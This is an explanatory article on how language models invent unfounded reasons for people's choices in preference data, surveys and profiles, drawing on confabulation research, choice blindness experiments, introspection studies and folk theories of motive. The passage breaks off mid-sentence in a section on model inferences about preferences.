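# Confabulated motives in machine-written accounts of human preferences

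## What does it mean for a machine to invent someone's motive?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an explanation for almost any human choice. Researchers and companies ask them why a person rated one answer above another, why a voter holds a view, or why a customer likes a design. The explanations usually read well, but they may not give the person's own reasons.

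*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot "What should I eat tonight?" and picks "Pizza!" over "Go eat steak". The paper points out that this person may like vegetarian options, enthusiasm or brevity. Each reason fits tonight's choice, but they lead to different predictions about the next one. Between "Pepperoni pizza!" and "Go eat salad", a vegetarian would take the salad, while someone who likes short, cheerful answers would probably take the pepperoni. The person may also have had steak yesterday, or tapped whichever answer came first. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, and Balepur and colleagues accept that they have no ground truth for the reason behind a preference.

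A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, computing how probable each possible next one is given the text so far and then adding one. Developers collect preference pairs in bulk to train these models. Each pair consists of two options, often two model answers, and a record of which one a person chose. Developers adjust the model so that it gives answers more like the chosen ones and less like the rejected ones. The record doesn't include the person's reason, so anyone who wants it has to ask the person or guess.

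### Preferences, motives and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". A choice is only evidence of a preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without mental states, but economists have largely not followed him. The difference between choice and preference matters for preference pairs because a tired annotator may tap the top answer without having any preference. Even a real preference can serve several purposes. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want warmth, a shelter or a sculpture.

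In ordinary speech, a motive is whatever moves a person towards an option, such as a desire, a goal, an emotion or a worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and adds that some reasons explain an action without favouring or motivating it. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because it helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A stranger asked to explain her decision would probably name obesity, because it is a good reason, and would be wrong about her motive. An earlier version of the entry illustrates the third kind of reason with Othello, whose jealousy helps explain why he kills Desdemona, though the consideration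 he acts on is her supposed infidelity.

With machine-written explanations it helps to sort reasons by where they come from. An *account* is a text that says why a person or group prefers something, and an *attributed reason* is a reason that the account assigns to them. A *stated reason* is one that the person gives when asked. An *operative reason* is a factor that in fact moved the choice, whether or not the person can report it. (Some philosophers use "operative reason" only for the consideration a person acts on. The wider sense lets in things like an answer's place on the screen.)

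The reason a model gives for a person's choice, the reason the person gives, and the actual cause can all differ. For example, a model might write that someone chose an answer about pizza because they avoid meat, while the person says the exclamation mark made them smile, when they chose it mainly because it was at the top. A reason attributed to someone is an *invented motive* when neither what they said nor how they choose supports it. An invented motive can still turn out to be correct, because the definition only requires that it lack this support.

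### Confabulation, from patients to programs

The word "confabulation", for a fluent but unfounded story, comes from medicine. The psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients who made false statements they believed were right, and he called the phenomenon "pseudo-reminiscences". According to *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011), the name "confabulation" came from later writers, including Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin. One definition quoted in the paper calls it an "honest lie", in which the patient does not intend to deceive and does not know that the story is false.

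*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a patient who had memory problems after frontal brain damage. He correctly reports that he is married with four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been thirty years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Adoption would reconcile his earlier claims, so it is a sensible explanation given the information he has.

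Most confabulations are less obvious. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him along. There was no friend, but the story was so ordinary that the radiologist suspected nothing, and only someone who knew MG's life could have caught the error.

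People then began using the word for false reasons as well as false memories. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a well-known experiment on a patient whose surgeons had disconnected his brain hemispheres to treat epilepsy. The experimenters showed a snow scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left, the one that controls speech. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a picture of a shovel to go with the snow. When they asked him why, his left hemisphere, which had no information about the snow, produced an explanation that connected the shovel to the chicken.

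Healthy people do something that looks similar. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Bortolotti discusses, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the rightmost, then explained their choice by qualities such as softness or colour. However, *Reason and less* warns that people who fail to notice what influenced them may differ from split-brain patients more than they resemble them.

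Bortolotti imagines three of these shoppers who can't be told apart by their answer, because each says the chosen pair was the brightest. Sylvia believed it was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief is false. Roberto was swayed by the pair's position and came up with brightness afterwards, so he confabulates. Swati was also swayed by position, but she took the question as a request for a good reason to choose the pair and never tried to report a cause.

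The shoppers also show why Bortolotti defines confabulation by poor grounds instead of falsehood, since someone without the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) similarly argues that a confabulated memory is defective because the apparent memory lacks the right causal connection to the past.

Writers on AI took up the word partly out of unhappiness with "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. Making things up without recognising them as wrong seemed to them a better description. Since then the technical definitions have gone in different directions:

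- *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and also arbitrary. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model names the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next, under identical instructions. A mistake that a model repeats consistently because of errors in its training data does not count.
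- Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for almost the opposite. They rephrase a question, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings. If the model never gets the answer right and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.
- de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, say that a model repeating false training data is simply misinformed.

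Suppose a model writes "wants vegetarian food" about everyone who chooses a pizza, on every run, because people often write that. It has picked up a *folk theory of motives*, a common assumption about why people in general, or people of some kind, act as they do. Kim and colleagues' test could count this as confabulation, but the semantic entropy definition would not. Both also need a known right answer, which the pizza record lacks. Bortolotti's criterion is easier to apply here, because one can ask what grounds an account has without knowing the right answer. By that criterion, confabulation is giving a reason, sincerely or just fluently, without access to what motivated the choice or evidence about it.

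De Boer and colleagues see the similarity between people and models mainly in observable behaviour, because both fill gaps and produce something coherent. The way they fill gaps may also have a similar origin. In Nisbett and Wilson's interpretation, the shoppers relied on general beliefs about what makes stockings desirable, and a language model relies on regularities in what people have written about desirable things.

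The rest does not carry over. A model has no lost memory of the evening, and "sincere" is a doubtful word for its output. More importantly, Roberto can introspect and still miss something about his own mind, whereas a model writing about Roberto can't introspect on his mind at all. It is like a stranger holding his receipt. A stranger can still give a good account if the evidence is good. If the pizza chooser wrote earlier in the conversation that they don't eat meat, the vegetarian account has real support. The fault lies in writing the same sentence just as confidently when the only evidence is a click.

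### The wrong reason and the wrong person

An account can give a reason that the person does not have. For example, it might attribute a preference for brevity to someone who never considered length.

A model can also take a motive that is real for some members of a group and attribute it to the wrong member. Suppose the model also learns that the pizza chooser teaches yoga, and writes that they wanted a vegetarian meal. Some yoga teachers would choose pizza for that reason, but this one eats steak on Fridays and chose it because they liked the exclamation mark. This error is harder to catch because evidence about the group appears to support it. A survey of yoga teachers might well find that some avoid meat and choose pizza for that reason, but it wouldn't show that this one did.

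Balepur and colleagues had models write a *persona*, a short description of a user who would prefer a given answer. Their instructions steered the models towards broad traits such as interests and information needs and away from protected attributes such as race. This helps prevent demographic stereotypes, but a persona can still stereotype people in other ways. For a memory aid linking "zephyr" to "sea-fear", one persona describes a "romantic thinker". This is harmless as a description of someone who might like the memory aid, but it becomes an invented motive when a reader takes it for a fact about a particular student who picked it.

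### Where these accounts turn up

False labels in preference data can affect how an assistant behaves. If a model labels thousands of pairs like the pizza one "likes brevity", and developers train an assistant on those labels, it may become curt with people who only wanted to avoid meat.

Some researchers use models as *synthetic respondents*, which answer a survey or test in place of people. A reason the model invents then becomes a finding about a public that nobody interviewed. Summaries of real public opinion carry a similar risk, since an official who reads the wrong reason for a vote may try to fix a grievance that voters do not have.

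A user profile can attribute an invented motive to a particular person. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a model-written profile of one annotator, a person who labels text for research. The profile describes someone who tends to avoid definitive judgments, often answers "Neutral" where the context suggests a stronger stance, and avoids assumptions that the text may not support. This makes the annotator sound both evasive and careful, and either trait could produce the same "Neutral" labels. A system that adapts to such a profile will treat the person as the profile describes them, quite possibly without their ever seeing it.

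A chatbot can also invent motives when it gives advice about other people. Someone might ask it why their sister turned down an invitation and act on the motive it gives, without the sister being in the conversation to object.

### Predicting, narrating, explaining

Many of these uses go wrong when people mistake success at one task for success at another. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three claims about large language models (LLMs) that people often confuse. The table applies them to the pizza case.

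| Claim | In the pizza case | Evidence that supports it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision prediction | The model foresees "Pizza!" | Accuracy on choices that researchers kept back from the model | Why the person chose it |
| Rationale generation | The model writes a believable reason for choosing pizza | Readers or experts judge the reason plausible, clear or informative | Whether that reason had anything to do with the choice |
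| Decision explanation | The model names what moved this person | Evidence that ties the account to a specified cause and rules out mere storytelling | Other people, tasks and settings |

A system can meet either of the first two standards and fail the third. Wang illustrates this for prediction with gambling. One pattern of risky choices may fit sensitivity to expected value, dislike of risk, dislike of losses, attention to striking outcomes, or plain noise, so predicting the pattern does not show which of them is at work. A good rationale, in turn, does not show that a model could have predicted the choice, because the model can write a good psychological explanation for a choice it has already been given. A system that does both well can be right about the choice and persuasive about the reason, with no link between the two. Readers' ratings measure *plausibility*, how believable an account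 seems, rather than *fidelity*, how far the attributed reasons match the reasons people state or the ones that moved them.

Wang thinks the best evidence short of explanation is reasoning that helps a model predict. A 2025 project by Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues trained language models to write out reasoning about people's risky choices while also predicting those choices. Wang grants that such reasoning counts for more than an appealing account added after the prediction. But the model may not have used the written reasoning to reach its prediction. Even if it did, the reasoning shows how the model got to the answer, which need not be how the person did. This second problem seems more serious for accounts of human preferences, because even a fully accurate account of the model's workings would not show how the person chose.

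Wang allows that models may be able to explain decisions, and sets out requirements for crediting them when they do. The paper offers an argument without a new experiment, but the core of the argument is hard to fault, and the pizza pair is already an example of it. How often anyone needs the third claim is more debatable. A service that only suggests dinner can rely on prediction alone. But someone who wants to use the reason to change the menu, the policy or the model needs the reason that actually produced the choice, because acting on any other may leave the choice unchanged.

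Wang considers the objection that people also misreport their reasons, so it may be unfair to hold a model to a stricter standard. Wang replies that this is grounds for more caution, because cognitive scientists already treat what people say about their reasons as data that need checking. That seems right about operative reasons. Still, the pizza chooser, unlike the model, was there for the choice, and how much that advantage matters depends on how well people know why they chose.

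## How well do people know their own reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson's classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) argues that people who explain a choice usually can't observe what caused it, so they infer a likely cause, much as a stranger would. If that is right, a real respondent's explanation is a poor check on a machine-written one, because both could be repeating common assumptions about why people make such choices.

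### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality, and they chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. The researchers found this by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

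In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some of the pairs were hints. For example, "ocean-moon" made students more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. On average, the hints raised the frequency of the words they hinted at from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. Some may have been right, since about half of those who gave a hinted word would have given it without the hint.

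People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a passage about the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who read the shorter version were shown the passage afterwards and predicted almost exactly the same effect.

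That result raised the possibility that people who go through an experience and people who only hear about it give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone they knew was attractive. Because different readers saw different versions, the experimenters could also calculate each detail's real average effect on the ratings.

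The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the outsiders' guesses and the real effects. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
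| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. Most people know that good grades make someone seem clever. For the other ratings, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects but still resembled the outsiders' guesses.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same folk theories of motives. In their example, a guest says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. The guest may have asked why people in general enjoy parties, come up with the usual answer, and checked only that nobody they strongly disliked was there. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report counts only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

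This affects tests that compare a language model's answers with those of real respondents. A model that has learned the usual explanation for why parties are fun will give the same explanation as the guests, even if that isn't why they enjoyed the party.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

The stockings experiment doesn't show that any particular shopper was wrong, because some would have chosen the rightmost pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals, using a card trick:

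1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind each one. The participant points to the face they find more attractive.
2. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve.
3. The participant picks up the card, which now shows the face they rejected, and explains why they chose it.

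Johansson and colleagues call people's failure to notice the switch *choice blindness*. The 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of faces, and the researchers made a switch in three of them. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and at most 26% counting every suspicion they voiced afterwards. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces were less similar. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a switch.

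Some participants gave explanations that could only refer to the face they had rejected, such as praising a woman's dark hair after choosing the blonde. Others gave explanations that could only refer to the face they had chosen, such as mentioning a smile when the woman on the card looked solemn. Many explanations were too general to fit one face better than the other. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found them just as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. So, at least for quick choices like these, detail and confidence are not signs that a stated reason is true.

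The experiment by Johansson and colleagues doesn't establish that people usually confabulate when they explain their choices, a more radical reading that they also mention. The participants had good reason to trust that the card showed the face they had pointed to, and false evidence about a choice can mislead even someone who usually explains their choices well.

The trick also works with food and drink. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two jams or two teas. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the containers before participants tried their choice again and explained it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

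People might know their reasons better when it comes to political opinions, which they have often had to defend. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested this during the 2010 Swedish election campaign in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. Volunteers marked how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left and right coalitions, such as that petrol taxes should rise. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other side, and secretly stuck it over the first. This changed an average of 6.8 answers for each of the 113 people who received altered forms.

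When the experimenters asked for reasons, people corrected 22% of the altered answers and defended the rest, often with coherent and knowledgeable arguments. 92% accepted an overall score that contradicted their original position, so a person's agreement with a summary of their views is weak evidence that the summary is right. On a 100-point scale, voting intentions also moved about 16 points towards the false score, compared with under 2 points in a group with unaltered forms. Hall and colleagues say that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, but this includes people who were undecided from the start. Only 10% switched completely from one side to the other.

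Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the procedure with 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election. Participants again missed many of the alterations, detecting 40% of them, but this time nobody changed their voting intention. In an online version, which 3,106 people finished, participants let 55% of the altered answers stand. However, they expressed less confidence in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they didn't ask to change them, which suggests that some trace of the original opinion remained.

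### When giving reasons changes the preference

Asking people for a reason can also affect the opinion they are explaining. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* describes a choice blindness experiment with two sessions about a week apart. The changes in attitude persisted in the second session and were clearest among participants who had been free to confabulate at length. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, also report lasting changes in two experiments.

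Giving reasons can shift preferences without any deception. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for the students who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams and 0.55 for the others, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an excerpt from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

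Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to judge. Someone judging jam, for example, might focus on chunkiness because it is easy to put into words. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses, and analysing reasons again reduced their agreement with experts. Rating every feature of every course also reduced agreement, and it made students see less difference between the courses.

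Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam study shows a failure of self-knowledge. The reasons students wrote closely matched the ratings they then gave, so the students knew what their new ratings were based on. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any, and may have mixed them up. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five is too few to draw a conclusion from.

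Students also have no obvious reason to like what experts like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude can be harmless, and that the new attitude may even be better informed, but they think the change can also have bad consequences.

For research on people's reasons, the difference between the two student groups' ratings matters more than which group had better taste. An annotator who has to write a reason before choosing between two answers may choose differently from one who just chooses. The reason might accurately explain that choice but give a wrong idea of what the annotator would have chosen without having to write one.

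### Was the pessimism justified?

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses in their own experiments. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The hidden influence may have been only one cause among several, so someone who named another cause could have been right.

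Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, go further and question whether the shoppers were wrong at all. They build on an argument that the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made in 1978. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before, and preferred the new pair unless it seemed worse, they would end up choosing the last pair on the right, because the stockings were identical. A shopper who follows this rule is judging quality, and position matters only because it sets the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, when it would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced them.

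On this account, many of the shoppers were more like Bortolotti's Sylvia, who really did choose by brightness, than like Roberto, who confabulated. The account is plausible, but Nisbett and Wilson never asked people how they had compared the stockings, so nobody knows whether the shoppers used such a rule. It also only partly supports the shoppers' explanations. Position was still an operative reason in the broad sense, because moving the stockings would have changed which pair people chose. A manufacturer who made the stockings softer because shoppers mentioned softness would be acting on a difference that didn't exist.

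The comparison with outsiders also has problems. Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. The study's design also made self-knowledge hard to detect. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the experimenters could measure what influenced readers on average but not what influenced any one of them. If one reader cared about grades and another about charm, averaging their reports would hide what each knew about herself. Newell and Shanks cite several later experiments in which people explained their own choices better than observers did.

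Other critics focused on how researchers ask. In the 1980s, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as scientific data, though only under certain conditions. People can usually report the thoughts they are attending to, for example by thinking aloud while they solve a problem. Someone asked afterwards why they did something may have to infer an answer, especially if they never had a thought that would answer the question.

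Newell and Shanks, drawing on Ericsson and Simon among others, set four requirements for asking people about their choices. A question should concern information relevant to the choice, come during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards, and give people the same cues they had when they chose, which help them remember. The answers also shouldn't depend on things that don't affect the choice itself, such as a wish to look good. By these standards, Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence for unconscious influences on decisions.

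Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that the critics are right about the poor measures but understate the evidence for unconscious influences. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson himself said in 2002 that the original 1977 claims were too far-reaching.

### A hundred choices between homes

To find out whether a person knows their own reasons, researchers need many of that person's choices and a way to work out what drove them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this in five studies with 1,144 people. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of these three studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants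 had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

The researchers started from a simple model in which people care about each attribute to some degree and add everything up. The value of home A is then

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Here a₁ is the home's score on the first attribute, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the weight the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen has a value of 0.695. One that scores 0.4 and 0.9 has a value of 0.48, so this person will usually take the larger home. The model turns the difference into a probability:

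P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

β measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. Morris and colleagues estimated the weights that best explained the 100 choices.

People also take shortcuts. They may decide by a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or notice only which home is better on an attribute and ignore by how much. The full calculation, these shortcuts and their combinations make six possible methods. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full calculation. Older studies had assumed that everyone did, so they had probably misjudged people's self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they already knew. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for at least 80% of the choosers.

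After choosing, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first homes study, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films.

About half the participants in the homes studies used only one attribute, so they could get a high score just by naming it. Excluding them lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The averages were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 when Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most important attributes, so participants weren't just good at knowing what they had ignored.

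Participants were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes. In the two homes studies, 35% and 36% identified exactly the right method, and 47% did so for films. About 17% would have been right by guessing.

The remaining two studies tested whether an outsider could report a person's weights and method as accurately as that person could. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one participant, a "decider", and then reported the decider's weights and method. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. The deciders' average correlation was still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also 24–35% more likely to identify the exact method.

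This is the stricter test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed, and the deciders passed it. They may have done so by remembering earlier choices or relying on theories about themselves, such as that they would hate a small home, rather than by looking inward. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their decider did no better than other observers. The source of the advantage hardly matters for checking a machine-written account, because the deciders still knew something about their choices that a motivated stranger with the full record did not.

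The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the average prediction for the choice of method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

Some features of the study probably helped participants. A table listed the attributes, which made them easy to notice and name. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't say they would have to report it later. Participants also described their choices in their own words, but the paper doesn't analyse those answers, so the high correlations are for ratings of listed attributes. Someone who writes an explanation from scratch has to think of the relevant attributes first.

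The study by Morris and colleagues also can't show whether people notice the effect of position. They shuffled the order of the homes and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. This exclusion is a sensible way to remove inattentive people, but it would also remove anyone whose choices depended heavily on position.

### When is a stated reason good evidence?

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different influences. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately when it is easy to notice, is a plausible cause, and has few plausible alternatives. Home size meets these conditions, but the position of a pair of stockings on a table doesn't. Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic about self-knowledge, however, in thinking that outsiders would generally identify the influences on a person just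 as well.

A stated reason is most useful when the options have visible features that the person can compare and name. A renter who says that size mattered more to them than the kitchen is probably right. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people can be accurate where they have learned explicit rules, as stockbrokers have for assessing shares, though they may be reciting the rule rather than recalling how they chose. Reasons for liking a face or a jam deserve less trust. Reasons for choosing one person over another may also deserve less trust because, as Morris and colleagues point out, people may not want to know about or admit to their social biases.

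It is best to ask people for their reasons soon after they choose. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what was in front of them and rely on common assumptions instead. If they are right, an annotator's explanation from a month later would sound more like a model's guess, and a match between the two would be weaker evidence that the guess was right. The deciders in Morris and colleagues' studies answered in the same session, after 100 choices, so a short delay need not ruin a report. Asking after the choice also avoids the problem in the jam study, although giving an explanation may still affect later choices.

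How well people know their own reasons depends most on the kind of influence. Nisbett and Wilson list several influences that people are likely to miss, including the order of the options, contrast with something they have just seen, the surrounding context, and the absence of something they would have reacted to. But even they accept that people know things about themselves that an outsider doesn't, such as their history, what they were paying attention to and what they intended.

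In the pizza example, "I don't eat meat" would therefore be strong evidence, because the person knows their own diet and it bears directly on the choice. "The exclamation mark made me smile" is weaker, because the person may well remember smiling but not know whether the smile affected their choice. "It had nothing to do with being at the top" is very weak evidence, however sincerely they say it. To test whether position mattered, researchers should vary the order of the answers and see whether the choices change.

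## Which folk theories of motives do models repeat?

Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders could often guess the reasons people gave for their judgments, because both groups relied on the same folk theories of motives. Some of these theories are wrong in a consistent direction, and psychologists have measured by how much. A language model that learned them from human writing could make the same mistake about everyone it describes.

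### Money and self-interest

In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked people whether they would give blood, and how many of their peers would. According to the blog Experimental History, 63% said they would do it for free and 73% said they would do it for $15, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the participants estimated that only 32% of their peers would give blood for free.

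In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 800 people in the US and 799 in the UK. Both groups overestimated how much payment would affect other people's willingness to donate, with effects of 0.59 and 0.57 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. They also overestimated how much being a smoker affects someone's views on smoking policy, with larger effects of 0.75 and 0.84.

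People make a similar mistake about work. *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (Heath, 1999) cites a survey of 486 people preparing for the US law school admissions test. Of these, 64% said they were pursuing law because it appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12% thought this was true of their peers, while 62% thought their peers wanted the money.

In Heath's own experiment, 74 MBA students ranked eight things that might motivate them at work. Four were external rewards: pay, benefits, job security and praise from a manager. The others were learning new things, developing skills, accomplishing something worthwhile and feeling good about oneself. The students then predicted how their classmates, managers at Citibank and the bank's customer service staff would rank the same list. Heath had real rankings from all three groups and promised $10 to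 anyone whose predictions were accurate enough.

Only 22% of the students put an external reward first for themselves, but 85% predicted that the customer service staff would. On average, they expected the staff to rank pay first, followed by security, benefits and praise. The staff ranked developing skills first and pay seventh. Only 12% of the students won the $10, though 62% would have won if they had assumed that everyone else shared their motives.

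The students didn't make this mistake about their classmates. Heath accepts that they may simply have had a stereotype of workers, but reports that two other studies found the bias in predictions about fellow students.

These studies compare people's guesses about others with what those others say about themselves. Someone who says they would give blood for free might not do it, and a bank employee may not want to admit that they mostly work for the pay. Heath reports that the bias remains after controlling for people's tendency to flatter themselves, but the comparison still relies on people's stated reasons, which may not be their real ones.

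### Accident or intention?

People may also see intentions where there are none. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, gave participants sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe arson or an accident. Participants who had to answer quickly judged significantly more of the actions to be deliberate. Rosset concludes that people assume intention by default. However, *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) found no such effect of time pressure, and its participants were faster and more consistent when they judged actions to be unintentional. So it isn't clear that people have this default.

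There is stronger evidence that people infer attitudes too readily. Heath describes a 1967 experiment in which people read a student's essay in favour of Fidel Castro. They thought the student supported Castro, even when they knew that someone else had assigned the topic.

This seems to contradict the findings about pay, since the essay's readers gave too little weight to an external cause while the MBA students gave too much. Heath thinks the results differ because of what observers notice. A salary is obvious to outsiders, while the person who earns it gets used to it. An experimenter's request is easy for outsiders to overlook, though the student who receives it notices it. If this is right, people favour whichever cause is easiest to see from the outside, rather than applying one general theory that others are greedy or sincere.

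### Models expect people to be rational

One folk theory that researchers have tested directly in language models is that people choose rationally. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, used choices between gambles. A gamble's expected value is its average payoff, which comes from multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding up the results:

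EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Many people would take a certain $3 over an 80% chance of $5, even though the gamble pays $4 on average.

Liu and colleagues asked five models to predict people's decisions in 9,831 choices of this kind, each already made by at least 15 people. They tested most of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table shows how closely the predictions matched the option with the higher expected value and what people chose.

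| Source of the choices | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, immediate answer | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |

Reasoning made both models better at predicting people, but it also made their predictions far more rational than people are. The results were similar when Liu and colleagues asked the models what proportion of people would choose each option. This check matters because a model that gives the same yes-or-no answer every time can't show that people disagree, which might exaggerate the gap. When they asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

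The researchers also tested what models infer about a person from a choice. They borrowed an experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X. Someone who takes X over two other sweets gives up more than someone who takes it over one, so the first person probably likes X more.

Psychologists often model this inference by assuming that people usually choose what they value more. The probability that someone chooses option j is

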